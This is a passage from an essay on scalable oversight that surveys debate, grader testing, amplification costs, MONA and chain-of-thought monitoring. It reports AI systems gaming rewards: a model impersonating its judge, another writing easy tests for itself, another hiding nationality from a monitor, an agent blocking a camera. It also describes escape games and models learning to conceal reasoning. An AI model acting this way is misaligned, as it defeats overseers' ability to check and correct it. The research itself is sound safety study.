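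In the prime number example, the estimator could give both subclaims a probability of 50%. The prover also does not know which subclaim is false, so it cannot reliably say which estimate is wrong, and it loses. The researchers proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. A later version, dated July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem.

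The protocol also rejects some true claims. If a claim depends on 100 independent subclaims and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%, the probability that all of them are true is 37%. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. One debater, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, either objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to contest. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob can check a random paper from those she counts as support, and he will catch her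 at least a quarter of the time. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, misrepresenting just one could change the result. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. This limits how much debate could help with a tunnel that is safe only if all 99 of its components are sound, since one can't tell from the argument which component might be bad.

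These proofs describe what good players would do, but training may not produce such players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a model with about a billion parameters to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, though models this small may also have been unable to play the game well.

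### Recent results with people and models

Debate helps human judges, but not by enough to make them reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five experiments. They chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read the models' arguments, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the wider topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which still left the groups wrong about a third of the time.

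Results for model judges were mixed. When given no instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, possibly by chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles whose solutions a program could check. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. This gives Sutton's argument some support, since the judge did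 not need most of the procedure.

A grader needs to be more robust when it is used in training, because the model can learn to exploit its mistakes, as DeepSeek found with step graders. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether it was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted, and earned a reward for each vote against it.

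| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy stayed high for much longer with it. With the judge alone, the model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and it did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

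The details give mixed support to hand-built structure. Without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words or fewer. The rule about who may object helped, but asking the model to set out its solutions in numbered steps, without a critic, made results worse than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Wells and others in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic learned to win with false objections.

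Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, called Houdini. From the results, they gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles, as in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

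1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

where *E*_G and *E*_H are the two players' ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then estimated how these ratings change with a model's general ability. From this they calculated how often oversight would succeed if Houdini started 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
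|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so Debate's large lead over the other games may overstate how well it works. It is more encouraging that better models were better judges, while debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability. In Backdoor Code, however, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

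The estimates allow for several steps of oversight, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, but the experiments tested only one step, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to. The percentages are therefore rough, but they do not support the hope that oversight will keep up simply because the overseers improve too.

### How to tell which grader is better

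Researchers can tell which of two chess programs is better by having them play each other, without a theory of chess. There is no comparable test for graders of transit designs. If a hand-structured grader scores one design higher and a trained grader scores the other higher, someone needs a further standard to decide which grader is right.

Researchers usually get around this by choosing tasks whose answers they know and hiding those answers from the grader they are testing. Stuhlmüller's judge has not read the article, and Kenton and colleagues' judge does not have the answers to the mathematics problems. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a general score for such tests, based on how much more a method rewards a model for telling the truth than for deceiving. Without the hidden answers in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, someone who saw only the judge's approval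 would have thought that the baseline model was getting better.

When a task has no known answer to withhold from the grader, the grader is usually judged by how well it agrees with experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared each of 100 pairs of research plans. The majority verdict of three model graders matched the experts' majority 69% of the time. After correcting for chance, that agreement is 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One model on its own matched them only half the time. But such a test cannot identify a grader that is better than the experts, because it counts each correct disagreement with them as a mistake.

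Developers can also check whether a grader behaves as a good one should. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested learned criteria for scientific writing by using them to compare text by human experts with text by a model. If the criteria measured quality, human text from better papers should have had a larger lead, and it did. The paper also found that weak graders did not distinguish the experts' writing from the model's. A developer with only a weak grader would conclude that the model already wrote as well as an expert.

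Success on hidden-answer tests does not prove that a grader is reliable in general. The tests use questions that somebody has already answered, and those may be easier to grade. A mathematics judge can sometimes work out the answer independently, but a transit planner cannot. If experts share a mistake, the answer key will contain it. And a grader that does well on a fixed set of examples may fail once a model has trained against it, as the judge did in the baseline.

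The critic's argument is therefore convincing for grading that researchers can test. Trained graders will probably overtake structured ones there, as DeepSeek's verifier suggests, and developers will probably then use them for work that nobody can check. But Sutton's history is not evidence that they would do that work better. Chess researchers gave up their favourite methods because those methods lost in public. When nobody can check the work, a grader that people find persuasive could replace a more accurate one without anybody noticing.

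Developers could partly test graders on past transit planning decisions. They could take pairs of competing designs from 30 years ago, withhold the outcomes, and ask each grader to predict costs and passenger numbers. Only the designs that cities built would have results to check against, and a model might already have read about them. The results could show which grader made better forecasts, but not which one made better value judgements.

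## How the cost of imposed decomposition changes with scale

Even if a person's subquestions gave a model good targets for transit planning, developers would want to know how much performance they would lose by using them and whether that loss would grow with scale.

### Two measures and three curves

Researchers can measure the competitiveness penalty as extra computation at equal performance or as lost performance at equal computation. The first is the factor *k* in the three versions of premise 3. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, notes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that past studies mostly reported lost performance, but he finds extra computation more natural because it translates into money. If a safer model always needs two attempts where its rival needs one, the penalty is 100%. If it needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, it uses 1.3 times as much computation,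 a penalty of 30%. Leike gives 40%, which includes the first attempt that any model would make. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes date from performance and cost, since a system can also lose by arriving late.

A simple model shows how the two measures behave. Let *C* be computation in arbitrary units, and suppose outcome training gives wrong answers at a rate of *C*^(−0.10). Decomposition could then follow one of three curves:

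- **Constant extra cost:** error = (*C*/2)^(−0.10), so decomposition always needs twice the computation.
- **Widening gap:** error = *C*^(−0.08), so each increase in computation helps less.
- **Upper limit:** error = 0.1 + 0.9 × *C*^(−0.10), so error never falls below 10%.

The exponents, the factor of 2 and the 10% floor are invented, and no experiment supports them.

In the second case, decomposition with computation *D* matches outcome training with computation *C* when *D*^0.08 = *C*^0.10, so *D* = *C*^1.25. The penalty, *k* = *D*/*C* = *C*^0.25, is about 5.6 at *C* = 1,000 and about 32 at *C* = 1,000,000.

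| | Error at *C* = 1,000 | *k* | Error at *C* = 1,000,000 | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | 50.1% | 1 | 25.1% | 1 |
| Constant extra cost | 53.7% | 2 | 26.9% | 2 |
| Widening gap | 57.5% | 5.6 | 33.1% | 32 |
| Upper limit | 55.1% | 3.2 | 32.6% | 56 |

At the smaller scale, the method whose performance has an upper limit seems to have a smaller disadvantage than the method whose gap widens. At the larger scale its disadvantage is greater, and once outcome training gets below 10% error, at *C* = 10¹⁰, the limited method can't match it with any amount of computation.

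The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If *k* grows with scale, the lost performance peaks at about 8 percentage points near *C* = 70,000 and then shrinks, even though *k* is still rising. If *k* stays at 2, the loss halves from 3.6 points to 1.8. Two methods' test scores can therefore converge because both are running out of mistakes to fix, even as the worse method needs a growing multiple of the better one's compute to match it.

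### The price of separate contexts

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, an early measurement from Anthropic, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one model 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The model, which shared its base with Claude 1.3, answered in three ways: it wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning, wrote subquestions and answers in one continuous text, or answered each subquestion in a separate context without seeing the original question. The last method, which the researchers called factored decomposition, is the closest of the three to amplification.

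They also measured faithfulness, or how well the written reasoning reflects what determines the answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning. In a second test, they put a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
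|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading hint | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy. Answering them separately lowered it by about four points but also gave most of the protection against misleading hints. Part of the drop may have come from badly worded subquestions, since the researchers had to revise their examples when the model wrote subquestions that made no sense in isolation. Training could teach a model to word them better.

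The study tested a single model using only prompts, so it cannot show how the loss changes with scale or what a model would learn from the divided answers. It also did not give the methods equal computation.

### Teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and roughly equal total computation. In a centralised team, one agent divides the task and combines the results, much as the person does in amplification.

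Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in Minecraft, centralised teams cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and teams whose members did not communicate cut it to 17.0%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

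Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, better models would gradually remove the reason to divide work. On software engineering, where most models were already above that level, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent. But the statistical term behind the threshold was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark, and they described it as only a directional pattern. A single agent's success rate also depends on both the model and the task. Single agents did well on PlanCraft, but teams might have failed there regardless of how well single agents did, because its steps have to happen in order.

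The comparison also depends on how the single agent may use its share of the computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of communicating agents, many of them about debate. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat one attempt by a single model, the advantage disappeared when the single model could draw several samples. In one set of results, covering 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt averaged 67.0% and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, but the discussion had made the answers worse, since a simple vote on the same five agents' first answers reached 74.7%.

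Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why dividing a question can lose accuracy even when every agent works well. Agents write their messages from the full text, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the text does. It follows that

lowest possible error from the full text ≤ lowest possible error from the messages

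Tran and Kiela gave single models and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Their questions required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, single models averaged 39.0%, teams that worked through subtasks in order 37.6%, and teams that worked on subtasks in parallel 34.2%. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for either approach to reason usefully.

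The inequality applies to an ideal reader, but real models miss things in long or confusing texts. Tran and Kiela therefore expected division to become competitive when a single model makes poor use of the text it is given. This fits the earlier results for recursive language models, where dividing the text helped GPT-5 most on questions that required comparing many pairs of entries.

These studies all tested finished models, and none trained a model on a team's answers. After training by amplification, a model answers alone, without passing messages, but it has still learned from a team's answers, which may lack information lost in the team's messages.

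### Whether the gains fade

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, repeated earlier comparisons with a stronger model. The original papers had reported large gains from teams of agents based on ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues ran the same team designs with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Benchmark | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Errors removed | Gemini alone | Gemini team | Errors removed |
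|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% | 87.7% | 63% | 90.2% | 93.2% | 31% |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.2% | 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% | 80.8% | 6% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77% | 85% | 35% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 13% |

The gain from using teams was bound to shrink somewhat, because Gemini made fewer mistakes to begin with. But teams also removed a smaller share of the mistakes it did make, which is better evidence that the benefit was fading. On MBPP, a team used more than five times as many tokens as a single agent for a gain of 1.2 points. AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the study, was an exception. Teams still did consistently better there, using 11 times as many output tokens and 220 times as many input tokens.

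In one of the failures, the team lost a correct answer it had already found. One agent solved a mathematics problem correctly, getting 55, but the summariser reported only that the three solvers disagreed. In the next round, the same agent no longer had access to its earlier solution. It concluded that it had misread the problem and answered 28.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that fixed structure mainly helps weaker models. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compares nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to Anthropic's Fable. Once designers had divided the work, model size barely affected scores on four tasks. A fifth task, naming a shape from a description of its features, could not be divided, and the smallest model scored 67% on it while Opus and Fable scored 100%. Such a structure therefore helps a developer with a small model, but a developer with a large one can gain only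 from the parts it leaves undivided. Those parts could be the most important ones in transit planning, if planning depends on seeing at a glance that a line runs through the wrong part of the city.

*SCOPE* (2026) describes a program that turns written policies into sets of simple questions for a model to answer. On the undivided tasks, three models averaged 63%, 75% and 89%. Dividing the tasks brought their results closer together, and weaker models needed more questions. The program starts its search with the undivided task and keeps whichever version scores best, so it can drop the decomposition when it doesn't help. The same approach could avoid a penalty in amplification, but it needs a score to compare the versions, and the tasks amplification is intended for don't have one.

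The pattern is not universal. *AstroMind* (2026) tests three models on reasoning about spacecraft behaviour, using a prompt that makes them divide the problem and check their work. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained more from this than Llama-3 did, and the paper suggests that a model must be able to track the physical constraints before the structure helps. The benefit may therefore rise and then fall as models improve, because very weak models cannot follow the structure and very strong ones do not need it. A comparison of two models could then show the benefit either rising or falling, depending on where the models sit relative to the peak.

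### Training on steps an overseer approves

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared two ways of training a model instead of two ways of using one. MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn a long plan that no person understands. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result, *r*(now), and for an overseer's estimate of its later usefulness, *r*(approval):

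*r*(MONA) = *r*(now) + *r*(approval)

The overseer estimates how useful an action is without seeing what it leads to. Training therefore rewards the model for learning a long plan only if the plan's steps look useful to the overseer.

Under MONA, the model still chooses its own steps, so this is not human-structured decomposition. But MONA restricts training to what an overseer can recognize as good, which could limit performance in a similar way. In the main experiments, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards, so only the method differed.

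In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests, and its programs passed those but did badly on a hidden set of better tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote programs that did better on the hidden tests.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewrites. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, which a monitor did not detect. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information.

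MONA earned less reward than ordinary training in both experiments, but ordinary training did worse on the hidden tests. The size of *k*, and even whether it is above or below 1, therefore depends on whether "error" means a low score on the training measure or a failure to do what people wanted.

The quality of the overseer's estimates also matters. In a small grid game, the agent needed to optimise only one step ahead when the estimates were accurate. With noisier estimates, it had to optimise further ahead to perform well, and when it optimised far enough ahead it learned to cheat by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces the perfect estimates in this game with those of a trained overseer. In small pilot runs, the best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the perfect overseer. A trained overseer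 that is merely cautious could therefore greatly reduce the agent's performance.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost always earn less reward than ordinary training. They give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking in them. They did not repeat their experiments across a range of model sizes, so the results do not show whether the loss of reward grows with scale.

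Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that supervising each step of a model's work may not hold back today's systems, and may even help them, since they are not very good at working things out for themselves. He thinks it would greatly hold back systems that are. A model trained this way learns only to make its next step look good to an auditor, whether or not its project succeeds. The auditor therefore has to pick out the one useful step from a huge number of similar ones. Suppose a model designing an aircraft proposes asking a supplier how it tempers the steel in its bolts. To judge whether this is worth doing, an auditor would need to know a lot about metallurgy and about the design so far. Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge, because their value often depends on hunches the model has built up during the work.

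A rough calculation shows how this could produce a widening gap. If an auditor has to review every earlier step before judging the next one, auditing a 10-step project takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work, or 5.5 per step. A 100-step project takes 5,050, or 50.5 per step. Auditors could reduce the work by keeping notes, checking only a sample of steps or, as in amplification, asking helpers who each know one part of the project. But helpers have to summarise what they know, and may leave out the detail that explains why the bolts matter. Byrnes's argument also relies on his expectations about how future AI will work, and nobody has yet tested it on the kind of system he has in mind.

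### Why the penalty might grow or shrink

The most convincing reason to expect imposed decomposition to hurt performance more as models scale is that some skills can't be divided into parts. As models improve, their scores on the divided parts of a task approach the maximum, and the remaining differences come from the part that requires seeing the whole at once. Longer contexts also weaken the main argument for dividing a text, as they did for the book-summarising template, but dividing it still loses information between the parts.

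Better subanswers have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams doing web research. For all three companies' models, teams did better with strong subagents and a weak coordinator than with the reverse. At least on that task, the quality of the subanswers mattered more than the quality of the decomposition, and amplification is designed to improve the subanswers in every round.

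The division can improve too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds, or sets of instructions and steps, for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to follow. The best scaffold raised its score by 0.423, to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it achieved with a scaffold inspired by human methods. But the gains shrank for stronger target models, and scaffolds could make those models give wrong answers to questions they had already got right. Model-written scaffolds reduce the penalty by giving up some of the human structure, so they support the case for amplification only if people can still follow the result.

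Cheaper calls alone don't make decomposition more competitive on cost, because halving the price of computation halves it for both methods and leaves the ratio *k* unchanged. The ratio falls only if decomposition can use cheaper models than the other method, as *SCOPE* suggests it sometimes can.

Distillation matters more, because it confines the extra computation to training instead of adding it to every use of the model. Suppose training on outcomes takes 1 unit of computation and answering users' questions over the model's lifetime takes 9. If amplification doubles the training computation, as it roughly did in 2018, the total rises from 10 units to 11. If developers instead used a team that needed four times the computation for every answer, the total would rise to 37. Studies of agent teams can therefore greatly overstate how much computation amplification would need. They can also understate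 its penalty, because they don't measure what happens when a model learns from a team's mistakes and then helps produce the next round of answers.

The evidence suggests that the penalty for imposed decomposition is probably not constant across all tasks. When one model can already take in the whole problem, imposed structure seems to become less useful, and sometimes harmful, as models improve. When the work separates naturally into parts, as in the financial tasks, dividing it has helped a great deal and may keep helping for some time. Choosing between transit designs includes both kinds of work.

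### A direct test

Measuring the penalty for amplification would require training models by different methods at several scales. Researchers could do it as follows:

1. Choose tasks with known answers, and hide those answers from everyone involved in amplification. Some tasks should divide easily, such as estimating construction costs from past projects, and others should depend on an overall judgement or on steps taken in order.
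2. Train models from one family with at least four budgets of computation, each ten times the last.
3. At each budget, train one model on the correct answers, one by amplification with people's subquestions, one by amplification with learned decomposition, and one on people's ratings of complete answers.
4. Count all the computation for producing training targets, training the model and using it. Report the hours of human work separately.
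5. Test every model on new questions, and calculate both *k* and the lost performance at several levels.

Researchers could use the model with learned decomposition to separate the harm from dividing tasks at all from the harm from relying on people's divisions. The model trained on ratings would represent what developers might do if they had no outcomes to train on.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a useful rule for such comparisons, which credits a method with a gain only over a rival that used at least as much of each resource being compared. One rival that did equally well with no more of those resources is enough to reject the claimed gain. The models trained on correct answers and on ratings should therefore be allowed to use any spare computation for longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

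The measurements would have to be precise. On the invented curve for outcome training, reducing error from 50% to 49% takes 22% more computation, and reducing it from 25% to 24% takes 50% more. A one-point mistake in a test score could therefore change *k* by half. At 25% error, a standard error of one point would require about 1,900 test questions.

Even a thousandfold range of computation might be too small to distinguish a widening gap from an upper limit. At *C* = 1,000,000, the two curves differ by only half a percentage point, at 33.1% and 32.6% respectively. At *C* = 10⁹, they would be at 19.1% and 21.3%, which a large test could tell apart. Researchers would probably detect a growing penalty long before they could tell whether it had a limit.

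A cheaper experiment could use MONA's adjustable horizon. Researchers could train models of several sizes to optimise one step ahead, then two, four and so on up to the whole task, using the overseer's approval to account for anything beyond the horizon. If larger models lost more performance from a short horizon, that would support Byrnes. The experiment would show whether relying on an overseer's foresight sacrifices more performance as models improve, but it would not measure how much performance is lost by using a person's subquestions.

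For the transit designs, the most important comparison is between amplification and training on ratings. A model trained on ratings might learn only to please its raters, as the model in the MONA experiment learned to pass its own easy tests. Amplification could then do worse than the model trained on correct answers and still outperform training on ratings, an alternative that developers could actually use.

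## Whether developers would accept the cost

Premise 4 is that developers use the stronger method. If so, even a moderate performance penalty would keep amplification out of the most capable systems. But developers sometimes give up performance for other things they want, and a training method whose steps people can follow might be one of them.

### Two kinds of system in competition

In its 2022 essay, Ought described outcome-based and process-based systems as "attractors", meaning that once developers settle on either kind, it is hard to leave. The pull toward outcome training is stronger because tuning a whole system to one measure nearly always improves that measure, even as the parts lose their separate meanings. Ought expected most digital systems to come under strong pressure toward outcome training, though less if developers got better at building systems from understandable parts.

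Ought proposed a safeguard, a part of the system that rejects changes blurring the roles of the other parts. The commenter who expected pressure to optimise whole systems for results also asked why maintainers would include it. Someone replied that maintainers have a selfish reason for caution, because if they tune a system for results without knowing how it gets them, it may behave badly in situations it did not meet in training.

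The first commenter thought modular systems were more likely to survive because developers can reuse the parts. To build a robotic arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements. It could also join a general action network to a general vision network that passes it a description of the objects. The second design is probably cheaper when training costs more than running the system, because many products can share the cost of training each network. But this does little to support amplification, because distillation produces a single model rather than reusable parts. Reuse also preserves only the boundary between the two networks, and a developer could still train each on outcomes.

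Another commenter doubted that understandable parts make a system safer. Thousands of lines of human-written code can fail in ways nobody foresees, and it may be easier to predict the failures of a system trained for a known outcome in a known environment. If so, developers who accepted a penalty to get understandable parts would get less safety than they expected.

Developers may also choose a method out of habit. Ought wrote that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that their taste in research favoured training on outcomes even where it worked worse. Sutton had the opposite worry, that researchers would become locked into human knowledge. If Ought was right, premise 4 is too generous to developers, but that would not help amplification.

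A commenter on *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* suggested that developers might never build amplification, even if it would work, because the engineering is too hard. The commenter noted as evidence that researchers had published a method for learning from human preferences in 2017, but very few leading systems used it. That example is now out of date. DeepSeek, for instance, used predicted preferences to train R1. Difficult engineering may therefore only delay a method, at least when the method makes a product more useful.

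### How small the penalty would have to be

Christiano gives rough figures for an acceptable penalty in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He measures a safe system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task, so a safe system that costs twice as much is 50% efficient. He thinks there is a good chance that society could cope with a 10% gap, but probably not a tenfold one.

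His reason is that gains from the more efficient system compound. He estimates that if unsafe AI made investments ten times as productive, the share of the world's resources behind it would grow 30-fold to 1,000-fold in a decade, so even a few people willing to use it would soon matter a great deal. A small efficiency gap is much less dangerous. If safe investments return 10% a year and unsafe ones 11%, the unsafe ones will be only about 9% larger after ten years.

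Informal pressure might close a small efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. Christiano expects researchers to prefer projects that they think benefit people, which would make it slightly harder for unsafe projects to hire and keep up. Regulation could add a little to their costs. He would be surprised if countries managed to block unsafe systems that were many times more efficient than safe ones. He therefore sees more value in raising a safe method from 10% efficiency to 90% than from 1% to 10%, and little need to reach 100%.

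In the invented example used earlier to illustrate distillation, amplification raised the total cost from 10 units to 11, which is about 91% efficiency and just meets this standard. The team of agents raised it to 37, or 27% efficiency, which falls far short. A method whose gap kept widening would eventually fail, however small the gap was at first. A method with an upper limit on performance would fail on any task beyond that limit.

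Human labour makes the standard harder to meet. As AI gets cheaper, human time becomes relatively more expensive, and Christiano concludes that efficient systems must eventually need almost no human labour. Amplification can meet this requirement if *H′* asks nearly all the subquestions, but not if people have to keep checking it closely.

A developer with a long lead could accept a larger penalty. Christiano considers a scenario, which he thinks unlikely, where the first advanced AI could overtake the rest of the world in a week. A safe version that was ten times less efficient would take ten weeks, which would be acceptable unless a rival was close behind. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* uses a formal model of competing developers and finds that safety tends to be higher when one developer is far ahead than when rivals are evenly matched. Safety can be especially low when the leader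 has only a small advantage, because those behind may give up safety to catch up. These are predictions from simple models, and they can be checked against how developers actually behave.

### DeepSeek's reward for a consistent language

DeepSeek knowingly accepted a small loss of performance when it trained R1, to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese. It added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language, in addition to the rewards for correct answers and for good responses to general requests.

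*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of the language reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, math scores were about the same, and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that developers always choose whatever scores highest on tests. But R1's users could see the benefit at once, and the loss was slight, so DeepSeek's decision was an ordinary commercial one. It shows little about whether a company would accept a loss for a safety benefit that its customers might never notice.

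Reasoning in one language is easier to read, but it can still leave out what matters. DeepSeek's safety training may have made R1's reasoning less informative. The model that judged whether R1's responses were harmful read the reasoning as well as the final answer, so R1 could earn a better score by keeping a harmful idea out of its reasoning. DeepSeek judged helpfulness only on the final answer, to interfere less with how R1 reasoned.

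### Leaving written reasoning alone

Other developers have said they avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. If they penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. As in amplification, the developer gives up a possible improvement so that people can see how a model reaches its answers.

*The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's March 2025 advice against putting strong pressure on leading models to make their reasoning meet particular standards. OpenAI had found that such training might improve performance in the short run, but did not remove all misbehaviour and could teach the model to hide its intentions. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues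 cautioned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that new training methods or larger models might make the reasoning less informative. By April 2026, OpenAI researchers were calling the monitoring of reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

Anthropic stated a similar policy in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, saying that it did not train against monitoring of the model's reasoning, with two exceptions. First, some examples from earlier models had passed through filters that could read their reasoning. Second, a technical error let the code calculating rewards see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which involved operating computers through their screens, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

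Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the model, but thought it might have improved the model's ability to keep secrets. On a test of completing a hidden task without alerting a monitor, the model succeeded in 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The report does not establish that the error caused the increase.

This was not Anthropic's first lapse. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a separate error had exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's chain of thought (CoT) to grading. The chain of thought of an earlier model, Opus 4, had also been open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood thought that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed the largest error. If 8% of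 episodes were faulty, the chance of finding at least one would be above 99.9%. For the smaller error, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, the chance would be under 1%.

Redwood praised OpenAI in the same post for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake, which it had found with a system it built to search past training runs for such mistakes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that a grader able to see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI found no measurable change in the grader's rewards and little change in its measure of how informative the reasoning was.

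Redwood wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. Some harmful effects could still have escaped the tests. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the penalized attempts would make up 15 in every million training attempts. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while OpenAI's general measure hardly changed. Redwood put the chance that the models had learned to hide something of this kind at roughly 3%.

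### Mistakes and competition

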